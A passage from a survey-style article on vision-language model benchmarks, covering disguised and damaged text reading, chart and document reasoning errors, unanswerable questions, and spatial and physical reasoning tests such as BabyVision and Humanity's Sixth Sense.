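AdvSpot also requires the model to put a box around the text. It scores the box by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure used in PASCAL VOC, where 100% is a perfect match. A third score, Joint@0.5, is the share of questions with both a correct answer and an IoU of at least 50%.

GPT-5.6-sol had the highest average IoU, 64.2%, but gave the right text for only 23% of the questions. On letters built from symbols, it usually located the text but couldn't read it, with an average IoU of 81% and an accuracy of 3%. These letters may fill much of the picture, though, which would make them easier to box than a tiny label.

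Other models gave right answers with wrong boxes. GLM-5.3-Flash answered 35.2% of the questions correctly but scored 15.9% on Joint@0.5, so more than half of its correct answers came with a poor box. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model may infer an answer from context without finding the text. But a poor box alone is weak evidence of guessing, because an odd string is hard to guess and a model can read a word well but be bad at writing its coordinates.

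A more controlled experiment compared 500 pairs of images with the same text in the same place. One image in each pair showed ordinary text and the other disguised it. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Disguise | Accuracy, ordinary → disguised | IoU, ordinary → disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 99% → 2% | 92.5% → 92.1% |
| Covered by a pattern | 100% → 74% | 91.8% → 90.5% |
| Formed by dots | 100% → 2% | 92.0% → 72.1% |
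| Formed by lines | 99% → 27% | 92.2% → 76.7% |
| Blended into an AI-generated scene | 99% → 24% | 91.9% → 40.5% |

Mirroring the text barely changed the model's boxes around it, but the model could no longer read it. Blending the text into a scene made both the boxes and the reading worse, so the model often failed to find the text. Pointing the model to the right region might therefore help with blended text, but it can't help much with mirrored text, which the model already locates.

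### Training on disguised text

ArmorOCR's training builds on the observation that changing the view of an image can reveal its text. Shrinking a picture, for example, can make letters stand out from the surrounding texture. Xu and colleagues trained a model to make such changes itself while answering. ArmorOCR instead learns to read the original image directly.

In the first stage, one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, the teacher, receives a resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed version of the picture, along with the correct text and a description of the disguise. A second copy, the student, receives only the original picture and writes an answer. Training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. In the second stage, training rewards the model for locating given text, reading a given region, finding all the text in an image, and answering questions.

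The first stage raised accuracy on AdvSpot from 29.8% to 46.8%, and the second raised it to 57.1%. Average IoU rose from 54.4% to 63.2%. The model performed about as well as before on three tests of ordinary OCR.

ArmorOCR's accuracy rose by 27 to 77 points on mirrored text, the three kinds of encoded letters, blended text and pattern overlays, but changed by between −3 and +10 points on the other seven types of disguise. Its training images were synthetic, with disguises such as letters made of dots, so it mainly learned to read the kinds of text it was trained on.

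The trained model learned more than the exact training patterns. On 400 new images with the same four kinds of disguise, generated by different methods, its accuracy rose from 7.5% to 59.3%. Its accuracy on AdvOCR rose from 21% to 56%, with a larger gain on synthetic images (12% to 68%) than on real-world ones (30% to 44%). On SmuggleBench, an independent test of hidden text, its score rose only from 13.3% to 17.1%.

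### When the picture is damaged

Text in an image can be hard to read because of accidental damage, such as creases in a receipt or blur on a street sign, rather than a deliberate attack. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduced OCR-Robust to measure how well models cope with such damage. It has 812 questions that require some reasoning about text, of which 482 are about receipts, handwriting, street scenes and similar images, and 330 are about charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

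Cheng and colleagues first tested six models on images with 18 kinds of damage. They chose five kinds that lowered scores and showed differences between models without destroying the text: two kinds of blur, elastic warping, snow, and a colour shift that misaligns the red, green and blue parts of the image. Each has three levels of severity, which makes 15 conditions.

Let *A* be a model's accuracy on the clean images, written as a fraction, and *Aᵢ* its accuracy in condition *i*. The measures are:

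- Relative Corruption Retention: RCR = the average of min(*Aᵢ*/*A*, 1) over the 15 conditions
- Worst-Case Retention: WCR = the lowest *Aᵢ*, divided by *A*
- Corruption Robustness Index: CRI = ∛(*A* × RCR × WCR)

On the charts, tables and diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 78.18% on clean images, with an RCR of 0.892 and a WCR of 0.624. Its CRI is therefore ∛(0.7818 × 0.892 × 0.624) = 0.758. The table compares the model with Gemini 3 Flash.

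| Model | Clean accuracy | RCR | WCR | Accuracy in the worst condition | CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 0.892 | 0.624 | 48.8% | 0.758 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5% | 0.980 | 0.860 | 61.5% | 0.845 |

Qwen had the highest clean score of the 18 models on this part of the test, nearly 7 points above Gemini's. In each model's worst condition, Qwen scored nearly 13 points below Gemini. Both averaged about 70% across the 15 conditions (clean accuracy multiplied by RCR), so the difference in CRI comes largely from Qwen's one very bad condition.

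Models with high accuracy on clean images are often robust too, but as Cheng and colleagues conclude, high accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. On receipts, street scenes and similar images, the four models with the highest clean scores had four of the six highest worst-case retentions.

Retention can also make a weak model look robust, because the model has less accuracy to lose. A pipeline that passed PaddleOCR's text to GPT-5.1 had an RCR of 0.982 on charts, tables and diagrams, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's, but it answered only 26.4% of the clean questions correctly. Robustness scores are therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

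### Why damage and deception test different things

When part of the text in an image is unreadable, a model can often fill it in from its knowledge of language. If blur on a receipt leaves "TOT_L", the word is almost certainly "TOTAL". A model could therefore do well on some damaged images by guessing well. OCR-Robust scores only the final answers, so it can't distinguish good guesses from better reading.

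Disguised text usually contains enough evidence to read it, but in a form the model has rarely seen. Knowledge of English doesn't help if the model doesn't recognize a pattern of dots as letters. In AdvSpot, Gemini 3.6 Flash read 73% and 80% of the text with the two kinds of image damage, but only 9–40% of the letters formed by symbols, dots or lines. ArmorOCR's training improved the reading of such letters far more than the reading of damaged text, which also suggests that the two are separate skills.

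A sharp misspelling is legible and its letters have their normal shapes, but a model's prior favors the correct spelling, which is the wrong answer. Sharp misspellings are therefore the best of the three for detecting guesses. Testers could also combine them with blurred names, codes and invoice numbers that context can't supply. A model that reads blurred words well but invents the missing digits of an invoice number is relying on its prior, when it should report that the digits are illegible.

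## Where do models go wrong on charts and documents?

A model has to read the text in a chart or document and work out what each word or number refers to. In a line chart, it has to match a line's colour to a name in the legend and its height to a value on the axis. In a financial report, a small "3" after a profit figure may refer to a footnote saying that the figure leaves out one division. A model that ignores the 3, or reads it as another digit, will report the wrong profit.

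Damage to the image seems to affect these connections more than it affects ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues tested models on blurred and warped images and found that, in the worst condition, models kept an average of 83% of their accuracy on documents and scene text but only 68% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

### A bar chart that starts at 50

Suppose a bar chart compares sales in two regions. The vertical axis starts at 50 and has labelled gridlines every 10 units up to 90. North's bar reaches 60, and South's ends halfway between 70 and 80. The bars have no printed values. By what percentage do South's sales exceed North's?

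| What the model does | South | North | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both bars against the axis | 75 | 60 | 25% |
| Compares the heights of the bars, as if the axis started at zero | 25 | 10 | 150% |
| Rounds South up to the nearest printed label | 80 | 60 | 33% |
| Matches the bars to the wrong regions | 60 | 75 | 20% lower |
| Reads both bars correctly but only subtracts | 75 | 60 | 15% |

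Each mistake leads to a different answer, so a wrong answer suggests its cause. If the axis started at zero, comparing the heights of the bars would also give 25%, and the answer wouldn't show whether the model had ignored the axis. If the bars had "60" and "75" printed on them, the model could answer without reading the axis.

### Charts that models can answer from their text

Many questions in ChartQA, a widely used 2022 test based on real bar, line and pie charts, are easy because the values are printed on the charts. In *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the test depends on this printed text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet copy the text from each chart without seeing the question or estimating unprinted values. The model then scored 74.1% when answering from this text alone, compared with 87.4% when it saw the charts. An ordinary blind test would miss this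 shortcut because it withholds the whole image, including the text.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) had already shown that scores on older chart tests could be misleading. They took 174 questions from three such tests and wrote new questions about the same charts. The accuracy of SPHINX V2, an open model, fell from 63.2% to 28.7%, while that of commercial models hardly changed. The researchers suspected that the open models had trained on data too similar to the tests.

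CharXiv contains 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Each chart comes with four questions about basic elements, such as axis labels, and one that requires reasoning about the data. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 84.5% on the basic questions and 47.1% on the reasoning questions. People scored 92.1% and 80.5% on the same questions.

For ChartMuseum, 13 researchers wrote 1,162 questions about charts from 184 websites, without help from language models. When a chart had no printed values, they asked for comparisons instead of exact numbers, so that each question had one clear answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.3% when given the chart images but only 15.2% when given just the text copied from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top model score, 63.0%. On a sample of 100 questions, the majority answer of three people was correct 93.0% of the time. Models' accuracy was 35–55% lower, in relative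 terms, on questions that depended mainly on visual comparison than on those that depended mainly on text.

### Which tests still separate the leading models

Surge AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, says ChartQA has been largely solved since the Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation of 2024, and leading models now score around 90%. DocVQA, an older test with questions about scanned pages, also leaves little room for improvement. Anthropic reported 95.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

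Models have since become much better at CharXiv and ChartMuseum too. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports top scores in July 2026 of 93% on CharXiv, 86% on ChartMuseum and 72% on ChartQAPro, a harder successor to ChartQA. Surge AI says many of the remaining errors appear to come from wrong reference answers.

High scores on the public CharXiv questions may overstate what models can do with new ones. The data company Mercor built a held-out extension of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the original and 82.7% on the extension, and three other models dropped by 9 to 11 points. The models may have seen some of the public questions in training, or the new questions may be harder. Human scores on both sets would help distinguish these explanations.

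Garre and colleagues at Surge AI made Chartography so that models' scores would differ again. It has 100 tasks based on charts that professionals use, such as survival curves, wind maps and share traders' candlestick charts. A specialist wrote each question, and three others checked it. The researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it. Where an answer requires estimation, the question's writer set an acceptable range to suit the chart, since a finely ruled growth chart allows a more precise reading than a wind map.

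| Test | Best model at release | Best score found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv (2024) | GPT-4o, 47.1% on reasoning questions | GPT-5.5, 94.6% |
| ChartMuseum (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.0% | 86% |
| ChartQAPro (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55.8% | 72% |
| Chartography (July 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 45.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 72.5% |

The top score on Surge AI's *Chartography* rose by more than 27 points in about four months, to the 72.5% that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. The benchmark's leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%. The test has only 100 tasks, so the differences among the top three mean little, but all three score clearly higher than Claude Fable 5.1, at 46.2%.

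### Swapping the legend

If a chart's legend shows Finance in red and Health in blue, swapping the two colours in the legend changes the right answer to a question about Finance, even though the lines don't move. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 26,689 items, made with a program that drew 900 charts and applied such changes. It also includes separate questions about the steps needed for each final answer.

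| Step | GPT-5.6-sol | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the legend | 91.1% | 86.2% | 79.8% |
| Match a legend entry to its line, bar or point | 84.4% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| Read the value | 78.3% | 62.3% | 47.6% |
| Answer a question that requires reasoning | 74.2% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| All steps for a question correct | 52.4% | 29.2% | 31.0% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the low figures in the last row show that models often reach right answers despite failing an earlier step. But most of the drop could occur simply because each chain has several steps, and an error in any of them counts against the whole chain. If GPT-5.6-sol's errors were independent, it would get about 57% of three-step chains and 45% of four-step chains entirely right, and its actual score lies between these figures.

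The altered legends are better evidence of shortcuts. In 61.2% of cases, GPT-4.1-mini gave the right answer both before and after a harmless change, such as moving the legend. When the change affected which colour belonged to which name, it updated its answer correctly in only 31.0% of cases. GPT-5.6-sol did about equally well on the two tests, scoring 76.9% on harmless changes and 80.2% on colour changes.

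Another shortcut is to infer a series' rank from its position in the legend, since in many charts the top legend entry is also the top line. Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct rank 58% of the time when the legend order matched the ranking and 30% when it did not. In the mismatched charts, 36% of its answers gave the legend position, which was about half of its wrong answers.

Accuracy also depends on how a chart distinguishes its series. Qwen3.5-27B matched bars and filled areas to the legend with 80% accuracy when they differed in colour, but 50% when they differed in texture, such as dots or hatching. When they differed in both, accuracy was 72%, so adding texture to colour made the task harder.

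### Axes that mislead

*Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one has a misleading design, such as an upside-down axis. Models rated a difference or trend on a seven-point scale, and the researchers computed the correct rating from the data.

The Deception Score is the average of |*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*| over all chart pairs, where *G* is the right rating, *O* is the model's rating of the ordinary chart and *M* is its rating of the misleading one. If the right rating is 3 and a model rates the ordinary chart 4 and the misleading one 6, the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting the error on the ordinary chart keeps a model's general weakness with charts from counting as deception.

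| Misleading design | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside-down axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 2.11 |
| Truncated axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Two axes with different scales | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Unsuitable chart type, such as a line joining unrelated categories | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.80 |
| Confusing map colours | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
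| Stretched or squashed chart | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.17 |

Upside-down axes caused by far the most trouble. Mistaking a moderate rise for a moderate fall moves the rating by four points, so a model that reversed half of such trends would score 2. Truncated axes had a much smaller effect. Comparison with the ordinary chart in each pair shows that the design caused the additional error. People might have made the same errors, though, since these designs are notorious for fooling them too.

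Gemini 2.5 Pro was already hard to mislead, with an average error of only 0.099 points. That error fell by 76%, to 0.024, when a first pass wrote out the chart's data and axis settings and a second pass answered using both these notes and the image.

*ChartAttack* (2026) also records the wrong answer that each manipulation should produce, so a tester can distinguish models misled by the manipulation from those that misread the chart in some other way. The collapse rate makes a similar distinction for animals with extra legs.

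### Tables, forms and long documents

Merged cells make it harder for a model to match a number with its heading. Suppose the heading "2025" spans two columns, "Plan" and "Actual", and "2026" spans the next two. If a model turns the table into plain text, "2025" appears only once and may end up above "Plan" alone. The model might then answer a question about actual sales in 2025 with the figure for 2026. A tester can check for this by asking the same question about a version of the table that repeats the year above every column.

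Forms often contain several fields that look alike. An invoice may have an invoice date, a delivery date and a due date, or a subtotal, a total and an amount due. A model can copy a value perfectly but take it from the wrong field. A question can reveal this error only if the fields have different values. If a customer has paid nothing in advance, for example, the total and the amount due may be the same, and the answer won't show which field the model read.

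In a long document, the model may also need facts from different pages. A chart on page 12 might show a region's share of sales and a table on page 40 the total, and the model needs both to calculate the region's sales. GDP.pdf, another Surge AI benchmark, tests reasoning over complete professional documents. Agentpedia, a website about AI, lists June 2026 scores of 29.8% for Claude Fable 5, 24.9% for GPT-5.5 and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores don't separate failures to find the right page from failures to read or reason about it. Newer models may do much better, as they did on Chartography.

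### Questions that the document cannot answer

A person searching a contract for a cancellation fee may not know that it doesn't mention one. CharXiv tests how models handle this situation by making one of the four basic questions about each chart unanswerable, for example by asking about a legend that doesn't exist.

*InSight-doc* (2026) collected 5,812 unanswerable questions about documents and research posters as training examples. Qwen3-VL-32B failed to decline 1,614 of them, or 28%. Some of those responses may have been correct, however. The poster questions were written from the full papers, and the study counted a question as unanswerable if GPT-5, using only the poster, gave an answer that differed from the original answer. That could also happen if GPT-5 misread a poster that contained the answer.

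Madhusudhan and colleagues instead made unanswerable items by altering answerable ones. Models and human annotators then checked the results, which left 2,079 items. With this method, testers have more reason to believe that the answer is missing, but the questions may be less natural than those people ask when they don't know what a document contains.

LegendBench creates unanswerable questions by hiding the legend. GPT-5.6-sol declined 95.3% of them, and nearly all its refusals were correct. GPT-4.1-mini declined only 4.1%, although it answered 64.2% of all the benchmark's questions correctly.

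A partly hidden legend is harder to handle than a missing one. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.5-27B declined 18% of the unanswerable questions when the whole legend was missing, but only 2% when just the relevant entry was missing. Some of its answers with one entry missing may have been reasonable, because a reader can sometimes identify that entry by elimination. The same model declined 77.3% in the main test, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the charts and questions used.

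### Misreading or miscalculating

Garre and colleagues conclude from models' written reasoning on Chartography that most errors come from seeing the chart incorrectly. In one task, every model found the largest flow into a sector of a flow diagram but missed three thinner ones beside it. In others, models picked the right curve and formula but misread one value, so the final answer was wrong.

Garre and colleagues tested 12 models at two levels of reasoning effort. Scores rose at the higher level for 11 of them, and the median gain across all 12 was 4.5 points. They take the uneven gains as further evidence that seeing is the main problem, because a model that misreads a value can't correct it by reasoning from it. But GPT-5.4's score more than doubled, from 14.1% to 29.6%, so at least some of its failures were not due to fixed limits of its vision.

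Some errors come from using a chart incorrectly rather than from misreading it or miscalculating. One task asks for the width of a stone apron that protects the ground below a drainage pipe. The flow is too low for the relevant curve. In that case, engineers take the curve's lowest value, 26 feet, and add the pipe's diameter of 4 feet, which gives 30 feet. Many models instead extended the curve beyond the chart. One arrived at 44 feet, partly by inventing a formula.

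LegendBench tests the earlier steps separately, which allows a rough estimate of how much misreading contributes. GPT-5.6-sol got 25.8% of the reasoning questions wrong overall, but 15.2% where it had answered the questions about the earlier steps correctly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate fell from 46.3% to 20.5%. Misreading the chart would therefore account for about two-fifths of GPT-5.6-sol's errors and just over half of Gemini's. The estimate could be too high, because charts that a model reads correctly are probably easier to reason about as well, or too low, because a model that read a value correctly in one question may have misread it in the next.

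## What do models miss about space and physical events in a scene?

Unlike a chart, a photograph has no printed scale, so a model must work out sizes and distances from a flat picture to decide whether a van would fit between two parked cars. Questions about space and physical events require several abilities, and for each one a model can take a shortcut that often works but sometimes fails.

| Ability | Question | Shortcut that fails |
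|---|---|---|
| Counting with overlap | How many mugs are on the shelf, if some stand partly behind others? | Count only the complete outlines |
| Left and right | Is the cup on the left of the woman who faces the camera? | Use the viewer's left instead of hers |
| Depth | If the "T" fell straight down from the shop sign, would it land on the stop sign? | Treat things that line up in the picture as lined up in space |
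| Following a line | Which bin does the line from the cup lead to? | Switch to another line at a crossing |
| Viewpoint | Can the diver see the black fish? | Assume that the diver sees what the camera sees |
| Hidden objects | How many blocks does the stack contain? | Count only the visible blocks |
| Support and balance | Which end of the see-saw goes down, with two boxes near the pivot and one identical box far out on the other side? | Choose the side with more boxes |
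| What happens next | What will the fish hit if it keeps swimming on its current path? | Choose a prominent object nearby |

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the questions about the letter, the diver and the fish, and the model got all three wrong. It answered that the diver had a clear line of sight to the black fish, although the fish was behind him.

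Some questions need several abilities at once. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPINBENCH* that to say what a scene looks like from another position, a model must recognise the objects from a new angle, work out where they are relative to each other, and imagine how this changes as the viewer moves. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

### Counting and position in simple pictures

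Many of the counting errors described earlier involved altered pictures, such as animals with an extra leg, but models also miscount ordinary scenes, as their low counting scores in HumanSightBench showed.

Models do much better on elementary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions, in groups of four closely related versions. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they got all four versions right across repeated attempts for only 85.8% of the groups. The best model reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

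Each group started from a question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed at least once in four attempts, so the high scores suggest that the newest models have overcome many of these failures. But the overall scores include text questions, and 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers were on visual perception. The top models' error rate on pictures is therefore probably higher than 2–4%.

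The words "left" and "right" are also ambiguous. "The car is to the left of the truck" can refer to the viewer's left or the truck's. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tests models on TableTest, a dataset of 4,032 simple computer-generated pictures of two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. The researchers asked for the same fact in several ways, and also replaced the picture with a sentence saying which object was on which side. The table shows the accuracy of two small open models.

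| Task | Llama 3.2, picture | Llama 3.2, text | Idefics2, picture | Idefics2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a statement is true | 86% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Choose a correct statement from four | 86% | 93% | 84% | 95% |
| Choose an incorrect statement from four | 44% | 85% | 43% | 86% |
| Complete "The ___ is to the left of the ___", or the same with "right" | 26% | 96% | 39% | 88% |

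Both models recognised at least 96% of the objects when these were shown alone. Two of the four statements were always correct, so guessing would score 50% on either multiple-choice task. When asked to choose an incorrect statement, both models scored below 50% with the picture but much higher with the text, so the wording can't be the whole problem. The models seem to have had trouble combining an awkward question with what the image showed.

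A model's bias toward certain answers can also distort its score. When Llama 3.2 had to choose a correct statement, 85% of the time it picked one that named the right-hand object first. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models, but they show how much a spatial score can depend on a single choice of wording.

*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) guards against such habits by testing every pair of objects in both directions, with one question about where the first is relative to the second and another about the reverse. "Left", "right", "above" and "below" are correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by favouring one of them. Mugs are usually on tables, so a model could also guess "on" without looking. To guard against this, the 820 photographs in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) show objects under a table or chair,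 or to its left or right, as well as on it.

### Puzzles for children

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, looked for visual tasks that need as little language and knowledge as possible. They took ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, then collected similar images online. Their benchmark, BabyVision, released in January 2026, has 388 puzzles of 22 kinds, and two experts had to agree on every answer. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

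| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Choose the view of a structure from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Match the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Solve a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Find identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Continue a pattern of rotations | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% |

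Chen and colleagues describe four types of failure, each with an example from Gemini:

- **Loss of fine detail.** Gemini had to find the piece that fitted a gap in a hexagonal structure. It described the candidates in words, such as one with a "shoulder" and one with a narrow "neck", and chose a piece whose outline didn't match.
- **Losing track of a line.** Three tangled lines joined a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.
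- **Failure to imagine a structure in three dimensions.** Asked for the side view of a pile of blocks, it listed the heights of the columns and chose the wrong outline.
- **Failure to find the rule behind a pattern.** In a row of octagons with coloured segments, it followed the position of one colour and missed how the whole arrangement changed.

Gemini scored 13.2% on tangled lines. Random matching in a puzzle with three lines and three bins is right one time in six, or 17%, so Gemini's score is about what guessing would achieve if most of the puzzles were that small. But it scored 83.3% on another line-tracing task, on which most models scored close to zero, so at least one model could evidently trace some kinds of line well.

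BabyVision's comparison with children is less precise than its headline suggests. The children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all came from a single school population and did only 20 of the puzzles. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a gap of about four puzzles. Some of the full set would also challenge older children, since adults scored only 77.8% on unfolding cubes.

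Chen and colleagues report that Gemini scored 53.7% on spatial perception and 46.2% on fine discrimination, but its scores on the individual puzzles imply that these two totals were swapped. Spatial perception was therefore one of its weaker areas, at 46.2%, close to its 43.4% on following lines and paths.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with 500 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 averaged 67.3 out of 100 across six abilities, compared with 95.3 for children aged six and seven, though only three children took part. It scored lowest on tracking, at 48.0 compared with the children's 95.8, and highest on visual memory, at 82.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that dividing an image into patches breaks up continuous lines. They didn't test this explanation by changing the patches, and Gemini's success on one of the BabyVision line tasks is evidence against a strict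 limit of this kind.

Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 new puzzles similar to BabyVision's, rewarding correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They also tested image generators on 280 puzzles adapted for drawn answers, since people often solve a maze by drawing the route. The best generator solved 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes or line-matching puzzles.

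All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The weaknesses they show may be much smaller in models from late 2026.

### Inferring what the picture doesn't show

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, released in October 2026 by researchers at the AI companies Scale AI and Elorian, tests more recent models on natural photographs and videos. Its questions are about what a scene implies, such as what someone else can see, whether an object would fit in a gap, or what will happen next. The test also covers people's intentions and social roles, which were the weakest area for most models.

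Guo and colleagues tried to exclude questions that models could answer just by looking more closely and questions that require specialist knowledge. Three rounds of human review cut 3,466 draft questions to 522, of which 288 use images and 234 use videos. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 compares each answer with requirements written by people. An answer is correct only if it meets every requirement.

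Twenty people scored 93.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. On the images alone, the scores were 94.1% and 55.6%. The review process had no step that removed questions models got right, so such a step can't explain this gap. The process did remove questions on which reviewers disagreed, which probably raised the human score.

The next table comes from a separate run with one attempt per question. It covers seven of the benchmark's 11 categories and includes images and videos.

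| What the question asks about | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects, weights or forces | 58 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| The view from another position | 50 | 44% | 40% | 38% |
| Whether things fit or work together | 41 | 56% | 56% | 34% |
| What is within reach | 27 | 22% | 59% | 52% |
| The mechanism behind a movement | 33 | 61% | 45% | 39% |
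| What happens next | 51 | 53% | 43% | 39% |
| The consequence of a change | 70 | 47% | 59% | 50% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score but did far worse than the other two models on questions about reach. It answered about 6 of the 27 correctly, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 5.5. It said, for example, that a white-haired man could touch a light pole without moving, but he was too far away. A total score for "spatial reasoning" can hide large differences in what models are good at, although with so few questions in this category, chance could explain much of the gap.

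In a blind test without the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% overall and 2.4% on the image questions. Guo and colleagues conclude from this that language priors can't solve the benchmark. But the prompt told the model not to guess when it lacked information, so the score may be low partly because the model declined to answer. The test therefore doesn't show how many of the correct answers given with pictures were lucky guesses.

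Some questions also seem to test close observation more than inference. One is whether the chains between a team of horses and a plough are bearing its weight. The reference answer is yes, because the chains hang straight and taut. According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on every attempt that the chains were slack. A model that could see the chains clearly would need very little further reasoning to answer correctly.

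### Does a still picture settle the answer?

A picture of a physical scene often leaves out a quantity that the answer depends on. Suppose a see-saw has two boxes one metre from the pivot and one box three metres away on the other side. Each box's turning effect is its weight times its distance from the pivot. If all three weigh *w*, the two sides have effects of 2*w* and 3*w*, so the single box goes down. If the single box is empty and weighs half as much, its effect is 1.5*w* and it goes up, even though a photograph could look identical in both cases.

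Friction raises the same difficulty. A block on a ramp will start to slide if tan *θ* > *μ*, where *θ* is the ramp's angle and *μ* is the coefficient of static friction, which measures how well the surfaces grip. For dry wood on wood, *μ* is roughly 0.25 to 0.5. On a 20° wooden ramp, tan *θ* is 0.36, so a wooden block might slide or stay. The direction of motion can be just as uncertain, since a ball photographed in mid-air could be rising or falling.

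The simplest remedy is to state the missing fact in the question, as specifying "identical boxes" does for the see-saw. Guo and colleagues use similar conditions when they ask where a fish will end up if it "continues to swim on its current path", or where a letter will land if it falls "with no sideways movement". These phrases rule out a turn or a gust of wind, so the answer depends on direction and depth, which the picture can show.

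A question writer can also choose a slope so shallow or so steep that the answer doesn't depend on the exact friction. For any ordinary value of *μ*, a wooden block will stay on a dry wooden ramp at 5°, where tan *θ* is 0.09, and slide at 45°, where it is 1. The writer still has to avoid pictures in which ice, glue or a hidden support is a reasonable possibility.

Sometimes the picture contains a trace of the hidden quantity. A sagging plank suggests a heavy load, and a flag shows the wind's direction. In an example from Elorian, a striped flag shows the wind blowing towards the camera, but the same three models answered "from right to left across the frame" every time. They described a direction in the flat picture when the correct answer was a direction in depth.

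Even with these precautions, a question can depend on an assumption that its writer didn't notice. In one item, Guo and colleagues ask whether two more white books would fit on a shelf between a light blue book and a separator. The reference answer is yes, because pushing the leaning books upright could make room. GPT-6 Astra answered no, because the gap was too small. Elorian reports that all three leading models answered on every attempt that there was too little space. The question doesn't specify whether the books may be moved, so the models may have interpreted it literally rather than misjudged the space.

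Guo and colleagues admit a question only if independent reviewers agree on the answer. This catches many ambiguous questions, but reviewers may all make the same unstated assumption, for example that people can rearrange the books on a shelf. A stricter review could ask each reviewer to describe a situation that matches the picture but in which a different answer is right. If a reviewer can easily do this, the question needs another condition or a different reference answer.

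Some questions can't be answered from the picture. In one item, the model must say what caused a pile of debris. GPT-6 Astra said that an earthquake had probably toppled the gravestones, but the reference answer is "cannot be determined", because several causes could have left the same pile. Nothing in the question's wording suggests that there may be too little evidence to name a cause. As with the car hidden behind a lorry, a tester could pair this item with an answerable one, such as a photograph of a digger still pushing the stones into a heap.

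## Do errors come from seeing or from reasoning, and do image tools remove them?

Suppose a picture shows a page with a hole and four torn scraps of paper, labelled A to D. A model has to choose the scrap that fits the hole and picks the wrong one. The error has at least four possible explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | In this example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
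| The encoder missed the detail | The four scraps produce almost the same vectors | No program can find the answer in the encoder's output, but a larger or sharper image helps |
| The language model ignored the detail | The model answers "A", as it would without the picture | A program can find the answer in the encoder's output |
| The reasoning failed | The model sees the outlines but forgets that it can rotate a scrap | An accurate description of the outlines doesn't help, but a better reasoner succeeds with the same description |
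| The model could not put the detail into words | It describes every edge as "jagged" | It does better when it can answer by pointing or drawing |

Several of these can be true of the same model, and even of the same answer.

### Different pictures, similar vectors

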